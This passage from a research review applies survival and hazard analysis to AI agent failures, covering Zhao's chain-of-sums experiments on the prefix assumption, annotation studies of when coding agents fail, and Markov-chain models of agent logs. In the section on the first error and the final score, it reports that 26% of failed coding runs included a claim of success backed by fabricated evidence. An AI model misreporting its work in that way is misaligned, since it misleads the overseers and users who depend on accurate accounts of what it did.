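A study that follows people from age 30 to age 60 can measure the risk in the later years among those who survived the earlier ones. In an agent benchmark, by contrast, the eight-hour tasks are separate tasks, not continuations of the one-hour tasks.

### The prefix assumption

Let P(s | c) be the chance that an agent is still on course after s steps, or s minutes, of a task with total length c. In this notation, the prefix assumption (that total length doesn't change how hard the shared steps are) is

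P(s | c) = P(s | c′) for every s up to the shorter of c and c′

The hazard during an eight-hour task depends on P(1 | 8), the chance of surviving the first hour of that task, and on P(2 | 8) and so on. METR's records contain only the chance of finishing a task, P(c | c), so analysts use P(1 | 1), the chance of finishing a one-hour task, instead of P(1 | 8). Both Ord's falling hazard and the rising hazard suggested by repeated runs depend on this substitution.

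The substitution might fail because an eight-hour programming task usually comes with more files and longer instructions than a one-hour task, and the agent has to cope with them from the first minute. The first hour of a long task could also be easier than a one-hour task, if large projects tend to open with an hour of routine setup.

### The twin argument

Suppose an agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks. The table gives two accounts of what happens during the eight-hour tasks.

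| | Prefix assumption true | Prefix assumption false |
|---|---|---|
| Success on four-hour tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Still on course halfway through an eight-hour task | 80% | 60% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Average hazard in the first four hours of an eight-hour task | 0.06 per hour | 0.13 per hour |
| Average hazard in the last four hours | 0.12 per hour | 0.05 per hour |

The hazard doubles in the first account and falls by more than half in the second, yet both produce the same end-of-task data.

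Zhao proves that a twin like the one in the first column exists whenever the agent's success rate does not rise as a task gets longer. To build the twin, Zhao plots the agent's chance of completing one task at each of its possible lengths and draws any curve through these points that never rises. Zhao then supposes that this curve describes the agent's progress through every version of the task. The prefix assumption now holds by construction, and the agent completes each version exactly as often as before.

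In a real benchmark each task has only one length, so the twin has to link different tasks. To build it, we rank the four-hour tasks and the eight-hour tasks separately, from hardest to easiest for the agent, and treat each eight-hour task as the continuation of the four-hour task at the same rank. This works as long as no eight-hour task is easier than the four-hour task it is paired with. The twin reproduces the agent's chance of success on every task, so more runs of each task don't help distinguish the twin from the truth.

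End-of-task data can still refute the prefix assumption in special cases. The simplest is when the agent succeeds more often on a longer task, and repeated runs can reveal a few others. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the others, but has an even chance on every 48-step task. The average success rate is 50% at both lengths, so single runs can't reveal the contradiction. Two runs per task can, because under the prefix assumption a task that the agent never gets through at 24 steps can't become solvable at 48.

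But the most plausible violation, in which a longer task makes its early steps harder, usually leaves no such trace. It only makes success fall faster with length. Suppose the cumulative hazard after s steps of a c-step task is proportional to

s^k × c^g

where g measures how much a greater total length raises the risk of every step. At the end of the task s equals c, so the cumulative hazard is proportional to c^(k+g), and an analyst with end-of-task data estimates k + g. An estimate of 2 could mean that risk rises steadily during each run (k = 2, g = 0). It could equally mean that risk is constant during each run but twice as high in a task that is twice as long (k = 1, g = 1).

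### The same chain of sums at two lengths

To test the assumption, Zhao needed a record of each step and a task whose short version is the beginning of its long version. The task comes from *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026). A model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies its current number by the next entry in the first list, adds the next entry in the second, and reports the result. For example, if the starting number is 2 and the first entries are 3 and 1, the result is 7. Every result is a single digit. The 24-step version has the same starting number and first 24 pairs of entries as the 48-step version.

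Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new instances (a starting number and its lists) and eight runs per instance at each length. Three used Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In a trial at length 48, that model made no mistakes in the first 24 steps, so Zhao doubled the lengths to 48 and 96. Both models reason before they answer.

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got the first 24 steps right when Zhao asked for 24 steps, and 573 of 800 (72%) did when Zhao asked for 48, although those first 24 steps were identical. The success rate on these steps was lower in the longer version for 65 of the 100 instances, higher for 17 and the same for 18.

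The statistical test compares each instance's success rate on the long version with its success rate on the short one. If length made no difference, the gap between the two rates would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Zhao therefore randomly flipped the signs of these gaps, and repeated this 20,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an average gap as large as the one observed. In the pilot, it did so less than once in 10,000 attempts.

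| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Loss of accuracy in the longer version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24, at lengths 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24, at lengths 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24, at lengths 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
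| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | First 24, at lengths 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48, at lengths 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption fails in every row. With the recommended settings, which make the model's choice of words less random, Qwen3-8B's losses came late. It lost nothing over the first six steps and only two points over the first 18. On steps 19 to 24, its failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when the task continued to step 48. The second model's losses were more spread out.

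Zhao decided how to analyze each experiment before seeing its results, but kept the dated plans private instead of filing them with an outside registry. The loss in the fourth row was only one component of that experiment's planned test.

### What made the early steps harder

Doubling the task gives the model longer lists to read and more steps to carry out. Zhao separated these two changes with two intermediate versions, one with short lists and one with long lists. Both ask for only half the steps and include a sentence telling the model to stop there. Going from the short task to the long one through these versions splits the loss into three parts.

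| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Double the length of the lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Ask for twice as many steps, and drop the sentence | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total loss of accuracy | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

Longer lists account for most of the loss on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. The effect of the request on Qwen3-8B is small and uncertain, with an interval from −3.5 to 5.8 points and an estimate of 3.7 in the replication. The effect is clearer on gpt-oss-20b, although 69 of the 800 longest runs gave no readable answer and were counted as failures. If all 69 had been right on the first 48 steps, the total loss would still have been at least 22.8 points, but the part due to the request could have been as small as 2.7.

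The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less text than usually causes trouble for a model, but they may make the right entry harder to find. Experiments on stronger models also suggest this. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on two simple lookup tasks. On one, accuracy was below 50% with 32 items and below 10% with 100, while on the other it was still above 65% with 100. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), every model tested copied less accurately as the text grew longer.

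Zhao looked for direct evidence of lookup errors. About two thirds of the first wrong answers were what the model would have got by reading an entry one or two places away from the correct one. But more than a third also matched an entry five or six places away, which suggests that many of the matches are coincidences among single digits. The longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write 1.4 times as much, so the longer reasoning may have caused mistakes.

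The effect disappeared when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The model's failure rate in each block of six steps was then between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The new task also had shorter lists and hid the model's earlier reasoning, so this result doesn't establish the cause either. To use the method in practice, someone would have to check the value at the halfway point.

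### Risk within the longer run

The hazard can also rise within each run, and Zhao tested this separately. If the second 24 steps are no riskier than the first, an instance with probability p of getting through the first half has at least probability p² of getting through both. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got through the first half of the 48-step version 72% of the time, so under that assumption it should have completed the whole version at least 51% of the time. Its completion rate was 49.5 percentage points below the average of p². The shortfall was 52 to 64 points in the later experiments on Qwen3-8B, and 13 points on gpt-oss-20b.

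This check compares two points in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. It shows that more risk falls in the second half than in the first for at least some instances, but not that risk rises at every step or for most instances.

Both effects were therefore present, and end-of-task data combine them. Using the replication with recommended settings and correcting for frailty, Zhao estimated the Weibull shape of the hazard as 7.5 from end-of-task results at several lengths and 4.2 from the steps within the 48-step runs. The end-of-task estimate was higher in all five such comparisons on Qwen3-8B. The size of the gap is unreliable because the method had overestimated the shape in some trials on artificial data. Its direction is more reliable, since a gap this clear appeared in only one of the 240 data sets Zhao simulated under the prefix assumption.

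These experiments cover two small models and one kind of arithmetic, which an agent with tools would do with a short program. The error rates also varied between sets of instances. On steps 19 to 24 of the short task, Qwen3-8B failed 1.8% of the time in one experiment and 5.4% in another with the same settings. The experiments still show that the prefix assumption can fail badly even when the shared steps are word for word the same, and that finding carries over to agents. How badly the assumption fails on METR's tasks is unknown.

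Zhao first tried the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but abandoned it. The instances differed only in how the discs were labelled. At one setting, 68 of 148 failures occurred at step 32, where the model misapplied the rule. Two runs of the same instance agreed barely more often than runs of different instances, because every instance contained the same difficult step. A record of each step reveals an obstacle that all the tasks share, which comparing repeated runs can't detect.

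### Other experiments on lengthened tasks

A test that supplies its steps one at a time avoids the problem. In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, the model receives a word at each turn, looks up the word's value and adds that value to a total. A run of 100 turns starts with the same inputs as a run of 20, so a change in accuracy from one turn to the next reflects what has happened during the run.

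Accuracy declined as runs went on. Qwen3-32B, answering without any reasoning, got nearly every first turn right but had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with correct ones. Smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard rises within a run even without earlier mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect, so their decline came from having their own mistakes in context. Decline caused by earlier mistakes doesn't affect the hazard if the first mistake already ruins the task, but it matters for tasks on which an agent could otherwise recover.

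Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured hazards directly over 400 steps. At each step, Qwen3-8B (with its reasoning switched off) received a record, processed it, increased a counter by one and reported whether it had seen the record's code before. The three parts behaved differently:

- The hazard of misjudging whether a code was new rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.
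- The error rate for processing the record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, though a moderate rise was not ruled out.
- The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

The first of these rose partly because the work changed. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier were harder to recognise, and they could occur only late in a run. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first. But it also began to report new codes as old ones. Across all 20 runs, it did this once in the first 200 steps and 39 times in the last 200.

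The counter had been perfect, but it went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. In another test, Serval changed one past counter value by 10, and the model carried the error forward every time. Reminding the model of the true value before each later message corrected the error within two steps.

Li and Chen studied total load rather than position in a run. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several into one prompt. The questions were unrelated, so an error on one couldn't cause an error on the next, but accuracy on each question still fell. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points on hard science questions when it received ten at once.

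When given several questions at once, the models spent less reasoning on each, even though they had plenty of room to answer. The amount per question was typically proportional to n^(−0.54) for n questions, so with ten questions each received about 29% of the reasoning it would have had alone. Questions that needed long reasoning were affected most. This looks like difficulty that rises with total length, because the model can see all the questions before it begins.

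Reduced effort doesn't explain the result for Zhao's chain of sums, because Qwen3-8B wrote more per step in the longer version (195 tokens, compared with 144). Zhao also tested sets of 24 and 48 separate sums, with no dependence between steps and no lists to search. With 48 sums, output per sum was slightly lower, as Li and colleagues would predict, and accuracy on the first 24 was 3.6 points lower. The effect therefore doesn't require dependence between steps. It is unclear whether dependence makes the effect larger, because it did on one reasonable scale but not on another.

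In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models up to 2,000 easy items at once, such as film reviews to classify and count. The number of items affected performance more than the amount of text did, and every model's success rate was below 20% at 2,000 items. A model with an independent error rate of one in a thousand per item would get all 2,000 right only 14% of the time, so the low success rates alone don't show that the items became harder.

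Two further studies recorded only whether the whole answer was right. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on shifting letters, adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum physics. On all 19 combinations of model and task, success fell faster with length than it would at a constant error rate. Raju and Netrapalli found the same kind of curve in most of their eight tasks. Accuracy was near 100% on short inputs, then dropped steeply. They attribute the drop to small inaccuracies in how a model weighs the parts of its input, which build up until the model gives a wrong answer.

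Differences in difficulty between instances can't produce these curves, because they make a hazard appear to fall. The remaining explanations are that risk rises within the run or that difficulty rises with total length, and the twin argument applies to them in full. Hou and colleagues explain their result by the first, with earlier steps affecting later ones. But in the formula they fit, every step in a string of N symbols has the same error rate, and that rate can grow with N, which is the second explanation.

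Splitting the work into pieces raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time on the quantum task from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Splitting would help under either explanation, because each piece is both a fresh start and a shorter task.

### A test for agent benchmarks

Zhao advises benchmark designers to build tasks in several lengths with the same beginning, and to record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint fixed in advance. A real agent might be asked to translate the 16 modules of a program into another programming language in a set order. The short version covers only the first four modules. In both versions, hidden tests of those four modules run as soon as the agent submits the fourth.

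A third version, which supplies all 16 modules but asks for only the first four, would help to find the cause. Any difference from the short version would come from the extra material, and any difference from the full task would come from the extra work. The agent should attempt every version of every task several times, with the runs in random order so that a slow server or a software update doesn't affect one version more than another.

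Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average difference. For example, later modules might reveal how an earlier one should behave, making some tasks easier in the long version while others become harder. Zhao therefore also estimates the average squared difference between each task's two success rates, which is zero only if no task's success rate changes. This estimate requires at least two runs of each version.

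If running every task at two lengths is too expensive, designers can assign each task to one length at random. Zhao simulated this by repeatedly splitting an experiment's 100 instances in half and using a different length for each half. The test detected the effect in all 200 splits of the replication and in 76% of the splits of the next experiment. This design can't detect changes in individual tasks that leave the overall spread of success rates the same.

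Pairing the two versions of each task would keep the number of runs manageable. If agent tasks varied as much as the instances in Zhao's pilot, about 45 tasks with eight runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point loss. METR would also need to time people on the first four modules in both versions, because a larger program may slow people down too. A second checkpoint, at twice the human time of the first, would show whether risk rises within the long runs.

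## Timing failures inside an agent's log

Checkpoint tests need purpose-built tasks, but most benchmarks already log every run. An analyst who can find the moment of failure in a log can estimate a hazard directly, without comparing tasks of different lengths. In a medical trial, time can be read from the calendar and deaths from death certificates, but an analyst working from a log has to choose how to measure time and which event counts as failure.

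### The choice of clock

An analyst can measure an agent's progress in steps (one action and the reply to it), tokens, minutes of real time or minutes of human work. Minutes of human work are suitable for comparing tasks, but a log doesn't contain them. At step 30 of a task that takes a person four hours, the analyst can't tell how many minutes of human work the agent has completed unless someone has timed people on the separate parts of the task.

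A run can be long by one clock, such as tokens used, and short by another, such as actions that change something outside the agent. Wang and colleagues mention a simulated vending business in which runs use more than 20 million tokens on simple decisions. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" worked for 22 minutes and took 98 actions, but only two of them changed anything outside the agent.

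Whether an agent's hazard falls as it works can depend on whether time is measured in steps or tokens. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% risk of failure at each step and rereads its whole log each time, and the log grows by 1,000 tokens per step. Step 10 then uses 10,000 tokens and step 100 uses 100,000, so the hazard per 10,000 tokens falls from 1% to 0.1% while the hazard per step stays at 1%. Because total tokens grow with the square of the number of steps, a Weibull distribution with a shape of 1 in steps has a shape of ½ in tokens. In general, if t is the time on the original clock and the time on a new clock is proportional to t^a, a shape of k becomes k/a.

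The best time scale for distinguishing compounding errors from capability walls would be the number of opportunities to make a fatal mistake. Steps come closest, though opening a file and rewriting a program each count as one step. The number of steps also depends partly on the errors themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

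Many studies give the position of an error as a fraction of the run. This fraction can describe finished runs, but it can't serve as the time scale for a hazard, because the run's final length is unknown while the run is in progress. The same error at step 5 is halfway through a run that stops at step 10, but 5% of the way through a run in which the agent loops until step 100.

### From the first error to the final score

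In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line. They marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign of trouble. (A different Zhao wrote *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.)

In one example, an agent tries to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command fails without an error message, and the agent assumes it worked. By step 6 it has committed to building a website in the wrong folder. Nothing looks wrong until step 23, when the version-control program returns a message that the folder is not a repository.

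| Moment | Step in the example | Median step in 1,184 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | 2 | 7 |
| Point of no return | 6 | 12 |
| First visible sign | 23 | About 16 |
| End of the run | After 23 | 27 |

The decisive error need not be the first one. In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. An error the agent will later repair can look the same at the time as one that will ruin the run, so annotators can identify the decisive error only after they know the result. Similarly, the point of no return marks the step after which annotators saw no recovery, but recovery may still have been possible. A direct test would restart the agent many times from its saved state at that step and count the successes.

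The estimated hazard depends on which event counts as failure. Dating failure to the end of the run makes agents appear to fail late, because they usually continue after the run can no longer succeed. Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after the point of no return. In another 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, with a median of 21 steps still to go. The timing of the first visible sign depends on both when the error happened and how quickly it shows. The agent's own report is also unreliable, since 26% of failed runs included a claim of success with fabricated evidence. The point of no return is the closest equivalent to death for estimating how risk changes during a task, and the decisive error is a reasonable substitute if recovery is rare.

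### Where errors start

Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 runs, of which 610 succeeded. The runs came from seven models, each used in three agent programs, on 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked the log and settled every label. The annotators agreed closely on the three moments, but starting from the same draft may have made their answers more similar.

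Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They looked for the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. In the 88 runs for which positions were comparable, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run.

Their symptom is the step at which the system submits its wrong answer or the run ends, which is a much later point than the first visible sign used in the coding study. The relatively long gap is therefore a poor measure of how long the evidence stayed hidden. In absolute terms the gap is short, with a median of 5.5 steps, because many of the runs were brief.

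Claude assigned the labels, and no human checked a sample of them. However, human annotators had already marked a decisive step in the same 88 runs for another purpose. The step Claude labeled as the origin matched the decisive step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37, and came later in 11. Some disagreement is expected because a wrong assumption can enter a plan several steps before an agent acts on it.

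Both studies found that errors start early, but this doesn't mean that the hazard falls. Early errors are also common under a constant hazard, because more runs are still at risk early on. If runs had a constant 9.4% chance of a decisive error at each step, half of those errors would come within the first seven steps, as they did in the coding study. The mean would be step 10.6, compared with the observed 11.9.

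Even this comparison uses only failed runs. Estimating a hazard also requires counting the steps in successful runs, just as calculating a death rate requires counting the people who are alive. The 610 successful coding runs could supply those steps, but the 95 multi-agent runs include no successes.

The median steps in the table for the decisive error and the point of no return are five steps apart, but the median gap within a run was only one step. Both occurred at the same step in 39% of failed runs, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps after the decisive error.

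The causes of failure are relevant to whether agents fail through compounding errors or capability walls. In 58% of the failed coding runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 33%, it lacked the knowledge or skill, which looks more like a capability wall. Most of the remaining 9% failed because of obstacles in the computing environment. But each system attempted each task only once, so we can't tell from the labels whether a fresh run would fail in the same way. For example, an agent may make the same unchecked assumption every time.

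Missing runs could also distort the timing. The researchers dropped runs that timed out or ended abnormally, and 1,197 of the 5,040 planned runs never finished properly. They then kept only the tasks with complete results. If agents in trouble are more likely to time out, the remaining runs under-represent long struggles. Treating the incomplete runs as censored would keep their completed steps but wouldn't fully remove this bias.

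### A regression with one row per step

Steps come in whole numbers, so the hazard at step t is simply a probability: the chance that the event happens at that step, given that it hasn't happened earlier. The chance of getting past step t without the event is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

To estimate h, the analyst turns each run into a set of rows, one for each step at which the event could still happen. A run that fails at step 3 supplies three rows, marked 0, 0 and 1. A run that stops after four steps without failing supplies four rows, all marked 0. A logistic regression then predicts the marks:

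ln(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The baseline α_t has its own value at every step, so the hazard can take any shape. Each x is a feature of the run, such as which model it used, and e^β is the factor by which that feature multiplies the odds of the event. Without any features, the fitted hazard at each step is the number of events divided by the number of runs still at risk, which reproduces the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

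Splitting a run into rows doesn't assume that its steps are independent. For a run that fails at step 3, the regression uses the product (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3), which is the probability of failing at exactly that step. However, runs of the same task share its difficulty, so the model needs an extra term for each task, which acts as a frailty.

The features may change during a run. For example, x₁ could be 0 until the agent makes its first error and 1 afterwards. β₁ would then measure how much more likely failure becomes after that error, which end-of-task data can't show. A large β₁ would not prove that the error caused the later failure, because both are more common on hard tasks.

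### Agents offered a larger reward for waiting

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies the model to a version of the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could have one treat immediately or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, a language model either waited or claimed one marshmallow, which ended the run. A language model that waited until the end received two. The event is the claim, and runs without a claim are censored at step 20.

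The experiment covered eight models in 84,540 runs. The instructions gave the model an age (child, adult, senior or none) and an attitude to marshmallows (craving, liking, neutral or none). The model either worked alone or saw what others had done, and questioning itself before deciding was either required or optional. These options combine into 64 conditions for each model.

About 17% of runs ended in a claim. The chance of a claim was highest at the first step, at about 6%, and low afterwards. Compared with agents playing an adult, the odds of claiming at any given step were 8.7 times as high for agents playing a child and 5.6 times as high for those playing a senior. Agents with a craving for marshmallows had about four times the odds of claiming as agents with no stated attitude. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices had no detectable effect.

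The researchers distinguish three shapes of hazard. GPT-4o-mini's stayed low throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's had an early peak, and Llama 3.1 8B's had both an early peak and a second rise in the last six steps. The evidence for some of these shapes is weak. The researchers classified the reasons for only 15 claims by GPT-4o-mini, too few to show whether its hazard was flat. They also put Qwen3-235B in the flat group in one table but use it elsewhere as an example of an early peak.

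A mixture of impatient and patient conditions would also produce a high hazard at the start followed by a low one. The regression adjusts for the conditions, but each model's survival curve still combines them. Agents in the study that see many others claim are more likely to claim and leave, so the same selection among survivors can lower the average share of claims seen by the remaining agents over time.

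Bogdanov and colleagues give a median time to claiming of about 17 steps, which doesn't fit the other published summaries. A survival curve that ends above 80% has no median. The figure is also unlikely to describe the runs that ended in a claim. The area under the survival curve, which is the average number of steps before a claim or the end, was 16.5. Since more than 80% of runs reached the end without a claim, the rest must have ended in a claim within about five steps on average.

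The experiment shows how well the method works when the event is unambiguous, the program records its exact time and every run has the same planned length. Claiming early is a choice the rules allow rather than a mistake, so the hazard describes how persistently a model waits, not how reliably it can complete a task.

### Long runs and hard tasks

A long run might be a warning sign if agents take more steps when they are in trouble. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 13 to 83% longer than their successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) re-examined this link in 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted the same 500 programming tasks.

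For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were on average 14 to 112% longer than successful ones. But each agent also took more steps on harder tasks and failed more of them. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer. They averaged 44.0 steps, compared with 39.6 for failed runs, on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed.

The reversal shows that task difficulty can create the link between length and failure. It doesn't show that taking more steps helps, because this comparison is between different agents, and the more successful ones also tended to read more of the program before editing it and to devote more of their steps to tests. We can't tell from either comparison whether a long run is a bad sign for a particular agent on a particular task. That would require repeated runs, and this collection has only one per agent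 and task.

The same study found 55 tasks that none of the agents solved. Twelve of these needed no more than ten changed lines in a single file, and human reviewers had judged that each would take under an hour. The best agents found the right file in all twelve, but in ten they misjudged where or how widely to change the program, for example by treating the symptom instead of the cause. Failure by so many agents suggests a capability wall on these short tasks. However, the same failures would appear if the answer check rejected a reasonable alternative solution, and one failed run per agent can't show that the agent's chance of success is near zero.

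*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) holds both the agent and the task fixed. It examines programs that read an unfinished log and predict whether the run will fail. The usual score for such a program is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

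Their example has two tasks, each with ten runs. The agent solves the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor uses no log data and assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second. It scores 0.90 overall, but exactly 0.5 within either task, because all ten runs receive the same risk.

Large collections behave in the same way, because almost all pairs of runs come from different tasks or models (more than 99.93% in the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used). A predictor based on difficulty alone scored up to 0.945 overall. Programs that read the early part of the log scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task by the same model, though their scores improved later in the run. To save computation by stopping runs early, a predictor would have needed a score of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

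A time-varying hazard estimated from pooled logs may therefore mostly reflect task difficulty. In the annotation studies, annotators who know the outcome can often trace a failure to an early error at the seventh step, but judging by the within-task scores, a program reading the log at that point can rarely tell that the run will fail. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 partial logs, it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return.

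These scores come only from agent-task pairs with both successful and failed runs, which made up 22 to 41% of all pairs, depending on the collection. If an agent always fails a task, there is no successful run to compare with the failures.

### Models that allow for repair

An agent can make an error, repair it and make another. Medical statisticians use multi-state models for illnesses that come and go. These models have a separate hazard for each kind of transition, such as healthy to ill, ill to healthy and ill to dead.

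Wang and colleagues' invented example of repair is a model of this kind. Its three states are clean, contaminated by an error, and permanently failed. If r is the chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, the shares of runs in the two working states change as follows:

clean at the next step = 0.97 × clean + r × contaminated

contaminated at the next step = 0.03 × clean + (0.95 − r) × contaminated

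All runs start clean, and at each step 5% of contaminated runs fail permanently. Without repair (r = 0), 11% of runs survive 100 steps (4.8% clean and 6.2% contaminated but still working). Even a 5% chance of repair at each step raises survival to 31%. A 25% chance (r = 0.25) raises it to 64% (58% clean and 6% contaminated).

Repair has this effect because a contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails. The probability that it fails before recovering is 0.05 / (0.05 + r). This is 1 without repair and 1/6 when r = 0.25, so at that rate runs recover from five out of six errors.

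The model also gives a hazard of permanent failure at each step, calculated among the runs that have survived so far.

| Step | Hazard without repair | Still working | Hazard with r = 0.25 | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15% | Almost 100% | 0.15% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 95% | 0.45% | 97% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 43% | 0.46% | 81% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 11% | 0.46% | 64% |

Without repair, the hazard keeps rising even though the underlying chances stay constant, because the longer a run has lasted, the more likely it is to contain an error that has not yet caused it to fail. Unrepaired errors could therefore produce a rising hazard, such as the one Zhao inferred from METR's repeated runs, even if the agent doesn't become more error-prone as it works. With frequent repair, the hazard levels off after about ten steps.

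The final score depends on how the scorer treats contaminated runs. If any remaining error counts as a failure, the success rate after 100 steps without repair is 4.8%, not 11%. Final scores alone aren't enough to estimate separately the chances of making an error, repairing it, and failing because of it, since rare errors that are always fatal and frequent errors that the agent usually repairs can produce the same success rate.

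Failed runs alone are not enough to estimate how often agents repair their errors. Wang and colleagues found that something in the log contradicted the error in 68 of their 95 failed runs. An agent acted on it in only seven of those, and never fully removed the error. But the sample excluded runs in which an agent repaired its error and went on to succeed, so these figures don't show that agents seldom repair errors.

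In the coding study, signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of the failed runs. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps. These figures support treating repair as a separate process, though easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to fix.

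The three-state model assumes that the chances stay constant and don't depend on earlier events. Wang and colleagues cite some evidence against this assumption. In one study, GPT-4's edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain part of this drop. Another study compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it.

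### A Markov chain fitted to logs

A Markov chain is a multi-state model in which the next state depends only on the present one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows how to fit such a chain to agents' logs. Success and failure are absorbing states, which a run never leaves. The other states are kinds of step, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying.

The simplest chain has a single working state. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 5% chance of finishing the task, a 1% chance of a fatal failure and a 94% chance of continuing. Its chance of eventual success is 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%, and its chance of success within 20 steps is 0.83 × (1 − 0.94^20), or 59%. Because a run ends when the agent finishes, a larger step budget can only raise the chance of success within the budget. In the three-state example, the task lasts a fixed number of steps, and survival falls as that number grows.

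With several kinds of step, a table of probabilities Q takes the place of the 0.94. The chance of success within d steps is

R(d) = s (I − Q^d) (I − Q)^(−1) r

Here s gives the starting state, I is the identity matrix, and r now lists the chance of finishing successfully from each state. (I − Q)^(−1) contains the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends. With this formula, a developer can estimate the success rate under a different step budget, or after a change to one part of the agent, without rerunning the whole benchmark.

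To build the chain, the method describes every step by features such as the tool used, whether the step was a retry and any error code. It groups similar steps into m states and counts how often one follows another. If state i occurred c times and state j came next in n of them, the estimated chance of that move is

(n + 1) / (c + m + 2)

The added numbers prevent any move from having a probability of zero merely because it didn't occur in the sample.

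Two tests then check the fit. The first compares the observed times to success with those the chain predicts. The second checks whether using the previous state as well as the present one improves the predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. The method accepts a chain only if it passes both. On 15 artificial sets of logs in which the next step depended on the last two, the first test rejected none of the chains and the second rejected all of them.

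The method also predicted new runs well. For each of seven artificial agents, it fitted a chain to 200 runs and predicted the success curve of another 200. The largest error at any step budget was 5.3 percentage points. However, Markov chains generated all these logs, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists, but not that real agents behave like one.

The chain assumes that the probabilities of moving between states stay constant throughout a run and that every run eventually succeeds or fails. Real agents may well violate these assumptions. If the logs mix easy and hard tasks, the current state is not enough to predict the next one, because earlier failed tests are evidence that the task is hard. Formulas for repeated attempts also assume that runs are independent, but runs with a shared difficulty are not.

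A chain fitted to runs that all stopped at the same capability wall, a step the agent cannot complete, would still predict that some future runs succeed. With five states, a state that occurred 100 times and never led directly to success is given a 1/107 (0.9%) chance of doing so.

The chain also can't distinguish states that look the same in the log. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder appeared to make normal progress for 16 steps after the run was lost, and the chain would put steps like those in the same state as real progress. A hidden Markov model, which the paper suggests trying next, could assign them to a separate state, but it would have to infer the difference from what happened later.

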